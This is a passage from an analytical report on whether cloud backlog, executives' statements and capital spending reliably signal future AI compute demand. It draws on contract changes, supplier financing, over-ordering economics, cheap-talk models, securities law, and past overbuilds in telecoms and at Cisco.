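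If OpenAI defaulted, Oracle could rent the machines to somebody else, and at the moment it would probably find customers quickly. On its September call, Oracle said it had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired during the quarter at a price 20% above the old one, even though most of those GPUs were at least four years old. But those contracts covered small amounts of capacity, at a time when capacity was short. A default by OpenAI might put so many chips on the market at once that the shortage would end and rental prices would fall.

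### Commitments that have already changed

Several of the large AI commitments have shrunk, slipped or ended since the companies announced them.

| Commitment | First version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planned compute spending | About $1.4 trillion over eight years (late 2025) | $600 billion in February 2026, then $856 billion in July |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | $100 billion | $30 billion |
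| Microsoft's rental of Oracle capacity | Contract from 2023 | Microsoft did not renew |
| Some capacity that Microsoft rents from other companies | Second half of 2026 | First half of 2027 |

OpenAI's spending plans are hard to compare, because the $1.4 trillion covered eight years and the February figure ran only to 2030. But OpenAI raised its own plan by 43% in five months, so its totals are a poor guide to how much compute it will use by a given year. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI shrank before it became binding. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) explains that the larger figure came from a letter of intent, which would not have counted towards anyone's backlog.

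Microsoft declined to renew a contract to rent AI cloud capacity from Oracle and had been turning off the capacity in recent months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026) reports that the deal covered older Nvidia hardware for the Bing search engine and that Microsoft's newer contracts with Oracle will probably continue. Backlog would have correctly predicted the payments under this deal, but it could not have shown whether Microsoft would renew. Renewals matter for any forecast that runs past the end of today's contracts.

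Other commitments have grown. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic's Azure commitment was $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025, and the minimum in the prospectus is now $44.9 billion. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within days, between two versions of the prospectus. So far, plans and letters of intent have shrunk, but none of the big binding contracts is known to have shrunk. However, most of those contracts are less than two years old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had no trouble raising money in that time.

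### When the supplier funds the customer

Many of the companies that sell compute to OpenAI and Anthropic also own part of them. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, a stake that Parameter valued at $135 billion when OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic on the day Anthropic announced its first Azure commitment.

Google's and Amazon's deals with Anthropic are the best documented. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, on conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and offered another $15 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Amazon's credit becomes available only as Amazon delivers compute, so each delivery also brings Anthropic money it can use to pay for that compute.

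Suppliers support other people's borrowing too. Augment Pulse described a debt deal of about $36 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom would cover part of the lenders' loss if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected. It was unclear at the time whether the deal had closed. Rijo reported that Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If a tenant stops paying, Google may have to pay instead.

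Critics argue that cloud companies inflate demand when they invest in their own customers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which then signs a $30 billion compute contract with it. The cloud company's backlog rises by $30 billion, but its own investment funds a third of the contract. If the developer could not have raised that $10 billion elsewhere, it would have ordered less compute, so the backlog partly reflects the cloud company's willingness to invest. The bigger backlog may in turn lift the cloud company's share price and make it easier to raise money for the next deal.

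These deals also concentrate risk. PitchBook (2026) pointed out that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders as well as its largest business partners. If demand for AI were lower than expected, a supplier could lose a customer and the value of its investment at the same time. It would then have less money to support its other customers.

Defenders reply that the compute gets used whoever pays for it. A chip draws the same power and does the same calculations whether a pension fund or Google paid for it. Oracle reported that customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs in the quarter to August, and said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. This reply is convincing for a forecast of next year's compute use.

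The case that the backlog will turn into compute use is less convincing for 2030, because some of that use depends on investors, who could stop funding it. A good test is how much of a developer's compute bill its revenue could cover. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, Zinner reported, so investors were paying for much of it. By the September quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue more than covered its compute bill. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion that quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, so investors still paid for about half of its spending.

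Supplier money also appears to explain only part of the backlog. Google's and Amazon's 2026 share purchases and credit lines add up to at most $50 billion, while Anthropic owes the two companies at least $231 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all $50 billion with them, it would cover 22% of the minimums. Supplier financing could still matter more than this suggests, since other investors may have put money into Anthropic because Google and Amazon did.

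### Why buyers ask for more than they need

Suppose an AI company needs 100 megawatts by next year, and each of three suppliers has an independent 50% chance of delivering on time. Asking all three for 100 megawatts each, instead of asking only one, raises the company's chance of getting the power from 50% to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). As long as asking is free, it should ask all three.

The suppliers then see 300 megawatts of demand from a customer that needs 100. On average the company ends up using 87.5 megawatts, 29% of what it requested. Even if its needs never change, its requests have tripled since last year if it asked only one supplier then, and they will fall by two thirds when the shortage ends and it goes back to asking one.

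Binding contracts discourage duplicate requests. A company that signed three contracts for the same capacity would have to pay for all three whether it used them or not, so it would normally sign only one. Duplicates should therefore be rare in backlog, though common in sales pipelines and waiting lists. Contracts that cost little to cancel fall in between, because a buyer could sign one as insurance and cancel it if its other suppliers delivered.

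Buyers may also inflate a single request. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) analyses a supplier that runs short and divides what it has in proportion to orders. Suppose it has 100 megawatts and two customers need 100 each. If both order 100, they get 50 each. If one orders 200, it gets 67 and the other gets 33, so the second customer has a reason to order 200 as well. If it does, each gets 50 again, but the supplier now has orders for 400 megawatts when the customers need only 200.

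The paper proved that under this kind of rationing, customers who understand the rules order at least as much as they would if supply were certain, and usually more. Their extra orders disappear once supply catches up, as they did for the network equipment maker Cisco in 2001. The problem is smaller if the supplier allocates goods by past purchases instead of current orders. Cloud companies mostly choose which customers to serve rather than dividing capacity in proportion to requests, which should weaken the incentive to over-order. But customers who don't know how a provider will choose may still ask for too much in case it helps.

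People over-order even when it gains them nothing. Sterman and Dogan studied this in *"I'm Not Hoarding, I'm Just Stocking Up Before the Hoarders Get Here"* (2015), using data from a classic management game in which four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they order from the next player up the chain, wait for deliveries and pay for unsold stock and late orders. In this version, all the players knew that customers would buy the same amount every week. The factory had unlimited capacity, and no player competed with other buyers for supplies.

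A player in this game never has a good reason to order much more than customers buy, yet 22% of participants placed orders of more than 25 times that amount. The researchers modeled how each player decided what to order. The model fit the orders much better when it included the possibility that players responded to late deliveries by building up stock and ordering beer they did not need. The effect was strongest among those who placed the extreme orders.

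The experiment suggests that some over-ordering comes from anxiety as well as calculation. Executives who have waited a year for chips may keep ordering too much for a while after they no longer have a reason to. But the result doesn't mean that a fifth of companies would order 25 times the compute they need, because players in a game risk very little, while finance departments review billion-dollar contracts.

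### Requests to power companies

Data centre developers can ask several power companies for a connection while they decide where to build, and asking has often been cheap. If duplicate requests are a real problem in AI, they should be easiest to find among these connection requests.

The totals are too large to take at face value. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* cites a second-hand figure from Eaton, an electrical equipment maker, that about 307 gigawatts of American data centres are under negotiation. Completing them at the 2025 pace of building would take roughly 15 years, up from 12 years in the equivalent figure three months earlier.

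Developers had asked AEP Ohio, a power company, to connect more than 30 gigawatts of data centres. In 2025 the state's regulators approved new terms under which a large data centre must pay, for up to twelve years, for at least 85% of the power it reserves, even if it uses less. Once developers had to make that commitment, requests fell by more than half, to about 13 gigawatts. Some of the dropped requests were probably duplicates, and others came from speculators who hoped to find a tenant later.

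Finished data centres also use less power than their owners requested. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, found that they drew about half the requested amount, and it now reduces its forecasts to reflect this. Owners may request more than they initially need so that they can expand, and a site rarely runs all its equipment at full power at once.

Together, these two corrections would reduce the 307 gigawatts to about 66 gigawatts of actual use, if 43% remained, as in Ohio, and the finished sites drew half of what their owners requested. This is only an illustration, because two states may not represent the whole country. The 13 gigawatts left in Ohio are still requests, and some of those projects may never open.

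Data centres have only recently begun applying for grid connections in such large numbers, so they don't yet have a reliable completion rate, but power plants, which wait in similar queues, do. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that only 14% of the generating capacity that applied for an American grid connection between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023. Data centres may do better, since many have rich customers who want them urgently. But a grid planner who counted every request as future demand would almost certainly overestimate demand by a wide margin.

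### Payments are easier to predict than use

For contracts with minimum payments, backlog should predict revenue well as long as the supplier delivers the capacity and the customer stays solvent. The growth rate of total backlog is a much worse guide. Microsoft's backlog grew by 51% in the year to September 2025, but Microsoft Cloud's revenue grew by 30% over the following year, to $63.9 billion in the September 2026 quarter. A forecast that revenue would grow as fast as the backlog would have given $74 billion for that quarter, about $10 billion too high. Repeating the previous year's revenue growth of 26% would have given $62 billion, about $2 billion too low.

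Minimum-payment contracts can also hide a shortfall in use. If a developer's customers need only 60% of the contracted compute, use could fall 40% short while the supplier's revenue stays the same.

In practice the gap would probably be smaller. The developer owes the money anyway, so it saves almost nothing by leaving the chips idle, and it can use them to train models or run experiments. Anthropic already uses most of its compute this way. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers, according to Kahn. Minimum payments may therefore keep compute use high for a while after customer demand weakens.

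When customers use and pay for compute depends on when data centres are finished. Under most minimum-spend contracts, a supplier that finishes a data centre late is also paid late, and some contracts let the customer cancel. Anthropic can cancel any part of its Azure contract that covers capacity Microsoft has failed to deliver, so construction delays could shrink Microsoft's backlog as well as postpone revenue from it.

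## What reasons do executives have to overstate or understate demand?

Backlog appears in company accounts, but much of what cloud executives say about demand is backed only by their word. Shareholders, lenders, customers, rivals and chip makers listen to earnings calls, and any of them may act on what they hear. Outsiders can't observe executives' intentions, so most claims about their motives are inferred from who would benefit.

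### Why an executive might exaggerate

A cloud company whose growth disappoints would rather blame a supply shortage than weak demand. In January 2025 Microsoft forecast that Azure would keep growing at about the same pace, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company lacked the data centres to meet customers' needs. Its shares fell 6% the next morning, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cloud Growth Constrained by Data Center Shortage*. Investors were already nervous about AI spending because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that it said rivalled American ones at a fraction of the cost. A shortage was the least damaging explanation Hood could give, because customers who are waiting for capacity are more likely to buy later than customers who have lost interest.

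Her explanation seems to have been mostly true, since Azure's growth picked up after more capacity became available. She also told analysts that Azure's non-AI services had grown more slowly than expected because of problems in Microsoft's sales operation, which a capacity shortage would not explain.

Executives also need to justify what they spend. In October 2025 an analyst told Hood that investors most often asked him whether the industry could earn back its investment or was in a bubble. She pointed to Microsoft's backlog of nearly $400 billion and said, "we know we're behind, we do need to spend". The shares still fell about 4% after the results, Millward reported. Any finance chief who is about to raise capex has a reason to say that demand exceeds capacity, whether or not it does. A company that borrows to build presumably wants to tell its lenders the same thing.

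Talk of scarcity can also bring in orders. When Jassy says that AWS has largely sold out its 2027 capacity, customers who had planned to wait have a reason to sign now. He may not intend this effect, since an honest executive with a real shortage would say the same. But buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so such remarks can help increase orders, which later seem to confirm what he said.

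We can also infer two motives for overstating demand. If chip makers and utilities believe a cloud company's growth forecasts and build more factories and power stations than the world needs, the company gets cheaper chips and electricity, while others own the unused capacity. Officials may also grant permits and tax breaks more readily to a project that seems urgent.

### Why an executive might play demand down

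Investors like high demand more than high spending. In October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell sharply after it reported spending more than $51 billion on property and equipment in one quarter and burning through more cash, according to ABC News, even though Google Cloud's sales had just doubled. Alphabet's overall growth had also disappointed analysts, so spending may not explain the whole fall. Amazon's shares dropped more than 6% in after-hours trading that Thursday despite AWS's fastest growth in nearly five years, but Amazon's total sales and profit had missed analysts' estimates. In July, by contrast, Microsoft's shares had jumped after it declined to raise its spending plan.

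An executive who wanted only to please shareholders would therefore describe demand generously and spending plans conservatively. The record since 2024 fits this pattern: shortages repeatedly lasted past their predicted end dates, and initial capex forecasts were usually too low. But the record would look much the same if demand had kept surprising everyone.

Revenue forecasts give executives another reason for caution, because investors reward companies that beat them, as Microsoft has nearly always done with Azure.

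Executives may also understate demand to get lower prices from suppliers. A memory maker has little reason to offer a discount to a hyperscaler that promises to buy every part it can get, so a buyer in the middle of a negotiation would rather sound as if it could wait. But executives also want suppliers to expand, which gives them a reason to overstate demand. They gain most from overstating it while a chip maker is deciding whether to build a factory, and from understating it when the chip maker is setting next quarter's price.

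An executive on a public call can't tell investors one thing and suppliers another. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker more honest with the first, or less. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a similar case, in which both investors and a competitor can see how a firm finances itself. If Hood exaggerates demand to lift Microsoft's share price, she may also raise the price Microsoft pays for memory. That cost should restrain her somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

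### How much can a costless statement convey?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker and listener want slightly different things.

Suppose demand could grow next year by anything from 0% to 100%, with every figure equally likely. An executive knows the true figure. Investors don't, but they know she wants them to believe a figure 10 points above it. If they believed whatever number she gave, she would add 10 points to the true one. They would learn to subtract 10, so she would add 20, and so on. Investors therefore can't rely on any exact figure she gives.

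The executive can still credibly choose between two words. Suppose she calls demand "moderate" if growth is below 30% and "strong" if it is above. Investors then expect growth of 15% when they hear "moderate" and 65% when they hear "strong", the midpoints of the two ranges. If growth is really 20%, she would like them to believe 30%. "Moderate" leaves their estimate 15 points below that and "strong" puts it 35 points above, so she tells the truth. If growth is 40%, she would like them to believe 50%, and "strong" brings them closer to that than "moderate" does, so she again tells the truth.

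The boundary between "moderate" and "strong" has to be at 30% growth. When growth is exactly 30%, the executive would like investors to believe 40%. That is 25 points from what they would expect on hearing either word (15% for "moderate" and 65% for "strong"), so she has no preference between the two. If the boundary were at 50%, investors would expect 25% on hearing "moderate" and 75% on hearing "strong". With growth at 45%, she would want them to believe 55%, which is closer to 75% than to 25%, so she would say "strong" when the agreed word was "moderate".

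Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives a general rule for examples of this kind. The speaker can use at most n different messages, where n is the largest whole number that satisfies

2 × n × (n − 1) × bias < 1

The table applies the rule to several biases, each given as a fraction of the whole range, so a bias of 10 points out of 100 is 0.1. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between what investors believe and the truth.

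| Bias (points) | Credible messages | Boundaries between them | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4%, 16%, 36%, 64% | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 13%, 47% | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 30% | 18 |
| 25 or more | 1 | none | 29 |

Even a small bias removes much of the detail from what the executive tells investors. With a bias of 25 points, investors learn nothing from her statements.

The highest message in the model is always the vaguest. With a bias of 2 points, the lowest message covers growth of 0–4%, while the highest covers 64–100%. Investors therefore learn more when someone with an interest in high demand admits it is weak than when she says it is strong. "Demand exceeds supply" resembles the highest message because it could describe a small shortage or an enormous one.

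Executives' forecasts should be somewhat more reliable than the model suggests. It assumes that the executive speaks only once, whereas Hood faces the same analysts every quarter and would lose credibility if they caught her exaggerating. But the model also assumes that investors know exactly how biased she is, and in practice they can't even be sure whether she is inclined to overstate or understate demand.

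### What does spending prove?

An executive can make a claim more believable by putting money behind it. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on a model in which a speaker who also gives up money can convey more than words alone allow. Amazon gets data centres for the $220 billion it plans to spend in 2026, rather than simply giving the money up, but it would lose much of it if customers failed to appear. The spending is therefore a costly signal of what its managers expect.

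A simple case shows what an outsider can infer. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $15 billion if demand is strong, but nothing if demand is weak. A company that cares only about this profit will build if

15 × (probability of strong demand) > 10

So if it builds, its managers must believe that strong demand is at least 67% likely. A speech could not establish that.

A company's spending is weaker evidence that it expects strong demand if it fears losing business to rivals than if it fears only waste. Suppose a company will lose $5 billion of existing business to rivals if it doesn't build and demand turns out strong. It will then build whenever strong demand is more than 50% likely. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described Meta's choice in similar terms in September 2025. He said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars,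 but that he saw a greater risk in building too slowly.

Spending reveals what managers believe, but they may be wrong. For example, according to a 1997 article from RISI, which covers the paper industry, executives at North American paper companies overspent on capacity because they seem to have believed that the high growth of the 1980s would continue. Growth slowed in the 1990s, just as the new capacity reached the market.

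Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than capex alone because they commit customers' money as well as suppliers'. They are weaker evidence when the supplier has also financed the customer, because both signatures may then reflect the supplier's optimism.

### What the law can punish

In the United States, investors can sue a company for damages under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and a regulation known as Rule 10b-5 if it misleads them about something important. They have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result.

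Forecasts have extra protection under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a "safe harbour" for companies' statements about the future. A company that misses a forecast is not liable to private investors if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even if the warnings were inadequate, the investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The Act lets a speaker refer listeners to written warnings, which is why Microsoft opens its calls by pointing to the risk section of its annual report.

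The safe harbour does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, from bringing a case of its own. It also doesn't cover a company's formal financial statements or forecasts made in an initial public offering, so an optimistic forecast is riskier in Anthropic's prospectus than on Microsoft's earnings call.

| Statement | Safe harbour? | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
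| Demand exceeds supply now | No, because it concerns the present | Very hard without internal records |
| The shortage will last until a given date | Yes, with proper warnings | Easy after the date, but an error does not prove a lie |
| Planned capex for the year | Yes, with proper warnings | Easy after the year ends |
| Backlog in the financial statements | No | Auditors can compare it with contracts |

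An executive who falsely reports a current shortage can't rely on the safe harbour, but investors would struggle to win a case against her. Courts dismiss these suits unless the complaint sets out specific facts that point strongly to fraud. The 1995 Act also generally stops investors from demanding internal documents until a judge has ruled on whether the suit can go ahead. The best evidence of a false shortage, such as records of idle machines, is in those documents. Even if investors obtained such records, the company might reply that it was short of one kind of chip in one region. Judges also tend to treat general enthusiasm, such as calling demand extraordinary, as talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

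A lawyer protecting Hood would therefore rather she said that demand is strong than that customers have asked for 400 megawatts Microsoft can't deliver. So the law may make honest statements vaguer even as it discourages outright lies.

Most of the other people who rely on executives' statements about demand cannot sue under Rule 10b-5, because only those who bought or sold the company's securities can bring a private suit. For example, a utility that built a power line because it believed an earnings call has no claim under the rule.

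### Announced capacity in other industries

If companies exaggerate their expansion plans to discourage rivals, we would expect them to abandon many of those plans later. *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) tried to explain which announced expansions companies abandoned in eleven North American pulp and paper industries. Its model classified about 90% of projects correctly.

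Projects without a date were by far the most likely to be abandoned. The estimates in Christensen and Caves's supplement imply that their odds of abandonment were about 30 times those of otherwise identical projects with a date. If a dated project had a 10% chance of abandonment, the same project without a date would have a 77% chance. Firms with small market shares also abandoned projects more often. A firm's record of completing earlier projects did not reliably predict whether it would finish the next one.

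Each unexpected project that rivals announced in the following year raised a company's odds of abandoning its own project by about 25%, or by about 63% when the researchers counted only projects in the same region. A company hoping to scare off competitors would want this effect, but it appeared only in industries with many competing firms. In industries that a few firms dominated, unexpected announcements made companies more likely to finish their own projects. Cloud computing looks more like these concentrated industries, so if Amazon announced a bigger plan, Google might become more likely to finish its own projects.

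American carmakers responded to one another in a similar way. *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Doyle and Snyder, 1999) compared 6,953 monthly production plans from 1965 to 1995 with the number of cars the companies then built. When one company announced a high plan, rivals tended to raise theirs, apparently because they took it as good news about demand. Rivals also built more than they had planned when a strike stopped one company's production, apparently because they saw a chance to take its customers.

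If hyperscalers treat one another's capex plans as evidence of demand, one company's optimism can spread to the others. Four companies raising their plans would then look like four independent judgments, even though three were partly copying the first.

The carmakers' plans were also too high, by 5.8% on average and by 8.6% when made at least 70 days ahead. Doyle and Snyder note that strikes, bad weather and missing parts would cause some overestimation even if every company reported its plans honestly. Hyperscalers have mostly spent more on capex each year than they planned, so a forecaster can't apply the carmakers' downward correction to them.

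Fertilizer makers completed a much smaller share of their announced projects. Choices' *Are Fertilizer Capacity Expansion Announcements Fake News* counted 31 new or expanded nitrogen plants that companies announced in the United States between 2013 and 2018. They completed 13, which had less than half of the announced capacity. The article argues that large producers may have announced plants to keep competitors out. Its figures only partly support this, because most of the 18 failed projects came from newcomers to the American market, who had no market share to defend. Some of these newcomers may have failed to find investors.

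Chen, Ho and Shih, in *Intra-Industry Effects of Corporate Capital Investment Announcements*, found that when a company announces a capital investment, its competitors' share prices fall on average. This gives executives a reason to announce investments, but it does not show that they act on that reason.

In cloud computing, small and inexperienced developers probably account for many of the doubtful plans, as small firms did in the paper industry. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres by satellite, argues that lists of publicly announced projects lean heavily towards speculative ones from such developers. A low overall completion rate for such a list would therefore be weak evidence of how often Microsoft or Amazon complete their projects.

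### Honest but too sure

An executive who honestly reports her forecast can still mislead people if she is overconfident in it. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey tested for such overconfidence in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), using 40 quarterly surveys of American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. In each survey, the executives were asked to forecast the stock market's return over the next year. They were also asked for a low figure that the return had only a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

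The actual return landed between the executives' two figures in 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts. It would have done so 80% of the time if they had judged their own uncertainty correctly. Their ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points. Even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of returns fell inside the ranges.

Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for stock market returns also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. They did so even though nobody can predict the market well and a finance chief should know much more about her own company's sales. Their firms tended to invest more, and investment rose in the years after such a finance chief took office. The researchers could not show that overconfidence caused the extra investment, since a company that plans to expand may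 choose a confident finance chief. Usually only 5–8% of those invited answered a survey, so the sample may differ from finance chiefs in general.

Experience helps only somewhat. Benefits Canada described a follow-up study by the same three researchers and two colleagues. Finance chiefs whose forecast range had missed the actual return widened their next one by about 7.5 percentage points, but they needed another 23.1 points to be well calibrated. Even those who had been forecasting longest never became well calibrated.

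This kind of overconfidence differs from optimism because the executives underestimated how far the outcome could be from their forecast in either direction. The finding is therefore a reason to distrust precise demand forecasts, but not to lower every forecast. When Jassy projects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, careful outsiders should probably allow for a wider range of results than he has in mind.

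### When executives speak against their own interest

Several leaders have warned that the industry may build too much, and these warnings deserve extra trust because they could hurt the people who made them. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that there would be an overbuild. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told the BBC in November 2025 that he saw some irrationality in the boom and that no company, including his own, would be immune if the boom collapsed.

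These warnings go against the speakers' interests less than they seem to. Nadella also said he looked forward to leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028 because he expected the building to push prices down. An overbuild by other companies would therefore benefit Microsoft as a tenant. So far prices have risen, as Oracle's higher rents for old GPUs show. Altman's warning was about investors, and OpenAI signed far larger compute contracts in the following months. Pichai's warning is the most convincing of the three because it applied to Alphabet too, but Alphabet more than doubled its capex the next year.

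An executive can sincerely expect an overbuild and still keep building, for the reason Zuckerberg gave. The warnings are therefore good evidence that these executives take the risk seriously. But none of the three said when an overbuild would happen or how large it would be, so forecasters can do little with the warnings except allow for the possibility.

In October 2025 Nadella explained why Microsoft had turned some business away. He said that a cloud company needs customers who also buy storage and ordinary computing, and that demand for AI chips alone is "really not a long-term business we want to be in". If he wanted only to make demand sound large, he would have had little reason to dwell on orders he refused. But he was answering a question about business lost to a rival, and saying he hadn't wanted it was the most flattering answer he could give. Microsoft had also just accepted OpenAI's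 $250 billion order, so its reluctance to depend on a few big customers clearly has limits.

Hood's account of how Microsoft limits its risk is easier to test. She said on the same call that processors and storage equipment don't "come into play" until customers' contracts start, and that the equipment lasts about as long as the contracts. If that is right, a fall in new contracts should reduce Microsoft's spending on short-lived equipment within a few quarters. But this doesn't protect Microsoft's spending on assets it expects to use for 15 years or more, which made up about half of the $34.9 billion of capex that quarter. That half included $11.1 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data centre sites. Hood had "very high" confidence that Microsoft would need all of that space, but no customer had signed a contract covering most of those years.

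Flexible purchases also make capex a weaker signal of demand. Suppose the company with the $10 billion data centre could save $5 billion by cancelling equipment if demand proved weak. It would then start building if it thought strong demand was at least 50% likely, instead of 67%. So when Microsoft starts work on a site, outsiders can infer less about how confident its managers are than if the managers had to commit the whole sum on the first day.

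## When have infrastructure companies misjudged demand before?

Since 2023 hyperscalers' spending and sales have mostly beaten their forecasts, so we need earlier cases to see how accurate such forecasts are when demand slows. Telecoms companies, equipment makers and the cloud companies themselves have all misjudged demand, sometimes while they were short of capacity.

### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

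In 1997 Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNet, estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. UUNet ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that join smaller networks. Dreazen reports in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* that O'Dell also said "the capacity crunch is real" and that demand would far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future.

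Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year:

2^(365 ÷ 100) = 12.6

In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), Coffman and Odlyzko estimated how much traffic American backbones carried. The table compares their estimates with the traffic that O'Dell's growth rate would have produced from the same starting point.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days |
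|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Traffic roughly doubled each year. Anyone who had relied on O'Dell's rate for the four years to the end of 2000 would have overestimated traffic more than a thousandfold.

The claim had some basis, because internet traffic grew almost tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, as web browsers brought the public online. Growth then slowed, but people kept repeating the old rate. Simple arithmetic could have shown them it was too high. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, by the end of 2000 each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and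 they used them for less than an hour a day.

In *Growth in the "New Economy"* (2000), Galbi, an economist at the American telecoms regulator, traced how the claim spread. Inktomi, an internet software company, printed O'Dell's estimate in a white paper. The Commerce Department repeated it in April 1998, citing Inktomi. By 2000 Reed Hundt, the regulator's former chairman, was writing, without giving a source, that all data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Later that year James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that such growth proved fibre supply could not meet demand. All four were probably repeating UUNet, though an outsider might have taken them for separate authorities.

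UUNet also seems to have measured the wrong thing. Galbi cites a UUNet source who said the company multiplied the capacity of its links by their length. If it extended a 100-mile network to 1,000 miles at the same speed, it counted the network as ten times bigger, even if customers sent no more data. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) recalled that O'Dell himself wrote at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. If both figures were right, the share of the network in use was falling by three quarters a year.

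O'Dell was right that there was a capacity shortage, but wrong about how long it would last. In a later message, Odlyzko summarised what veteran engineers had told him. Equipment makers could not supply what the networks needed in 1997, which was partly why traffic growth slowed. The networks then added capacity very quickly in 1997 and 1998, which made the old growth rate look believable again.

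Many of these engineers knew by the late 1990s that the growth claim was false, but didn't say so in public. One network operator, Genuity, feared that reporting slower growth would make people think it was losing customers to rivals. Others found the claim useful when they asked their managers for money. AT&T staff had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold. Some seemed disappointed to learn that total internet traffic was only doubling, although this meant that AT&T was gaining market share.

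A British case shows how easily people can overestimate suppressed demand. In May 1998 JANET, the network for British universities, doubled the capacity of its link to America. JANET said in a press release that afternoon use had soon passed 80 megabits a second, out of a new total of 90, and cited this as evidence of suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, while average use on working days had fallen from about 58% of capacity to about 35%. The old link had held back some traffic, but much less than JANET implied.

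Dreazen reported that companies used only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States. That number exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre in it, so companies laid many spare strands. But the price of network capacity fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, to about an eighth of its starting level, and most long-distance data carriers went bankrupt.

Even the sceptics were probably too optimistic about later years. Coffman and Odlyzko thought traffic could keep doubling annually for the rest of the decade, which would roughly balance supply and demand within a few years. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, soon put growth in 2003 as low as 40%. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) reports that traffic at the exchange points where networks meet grew by 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024.

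### Cisco from shortage to surplus

Cisco made much of the equipment that directed this traffic. In May 2000 its sales were 55% higher than a year earlier, and its chief executive, John Chambers, warned that parts shortages could limit sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco Tops Expectations for 9th Straight Quarter* (2000). That November, its finance chief, Larry Carter, forecast that sales would rise by 50–60% in the fiscal year to July 2001 (CNNfn, 2000).

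They rose by 18%. Sales had grown 55% the year before, so Carter's forecast was no better than repeating the past trend.

There were warnings at the time. Chambers said in November that sales to small American phone companies were sluggish, but he expected growth in data equipment to offset weakness in voice equipment. Lucent, a rival, had lent money to such companies and was setting aside more for bad debts. Some of Cisco's orders were also duplicates.

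In February 2001 Cisco cut its growth forecast for the year to 40%. Its chief executive, John Chambers, said customers now waited four to five weeks for some products instead of eight to twelve, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Cisco misses earnings forecast* (2001). He presented this as the end of a supply problem. Shorter waits can also mean that customers are ordering less, and within weeks it was clear that Cisco's customers were.

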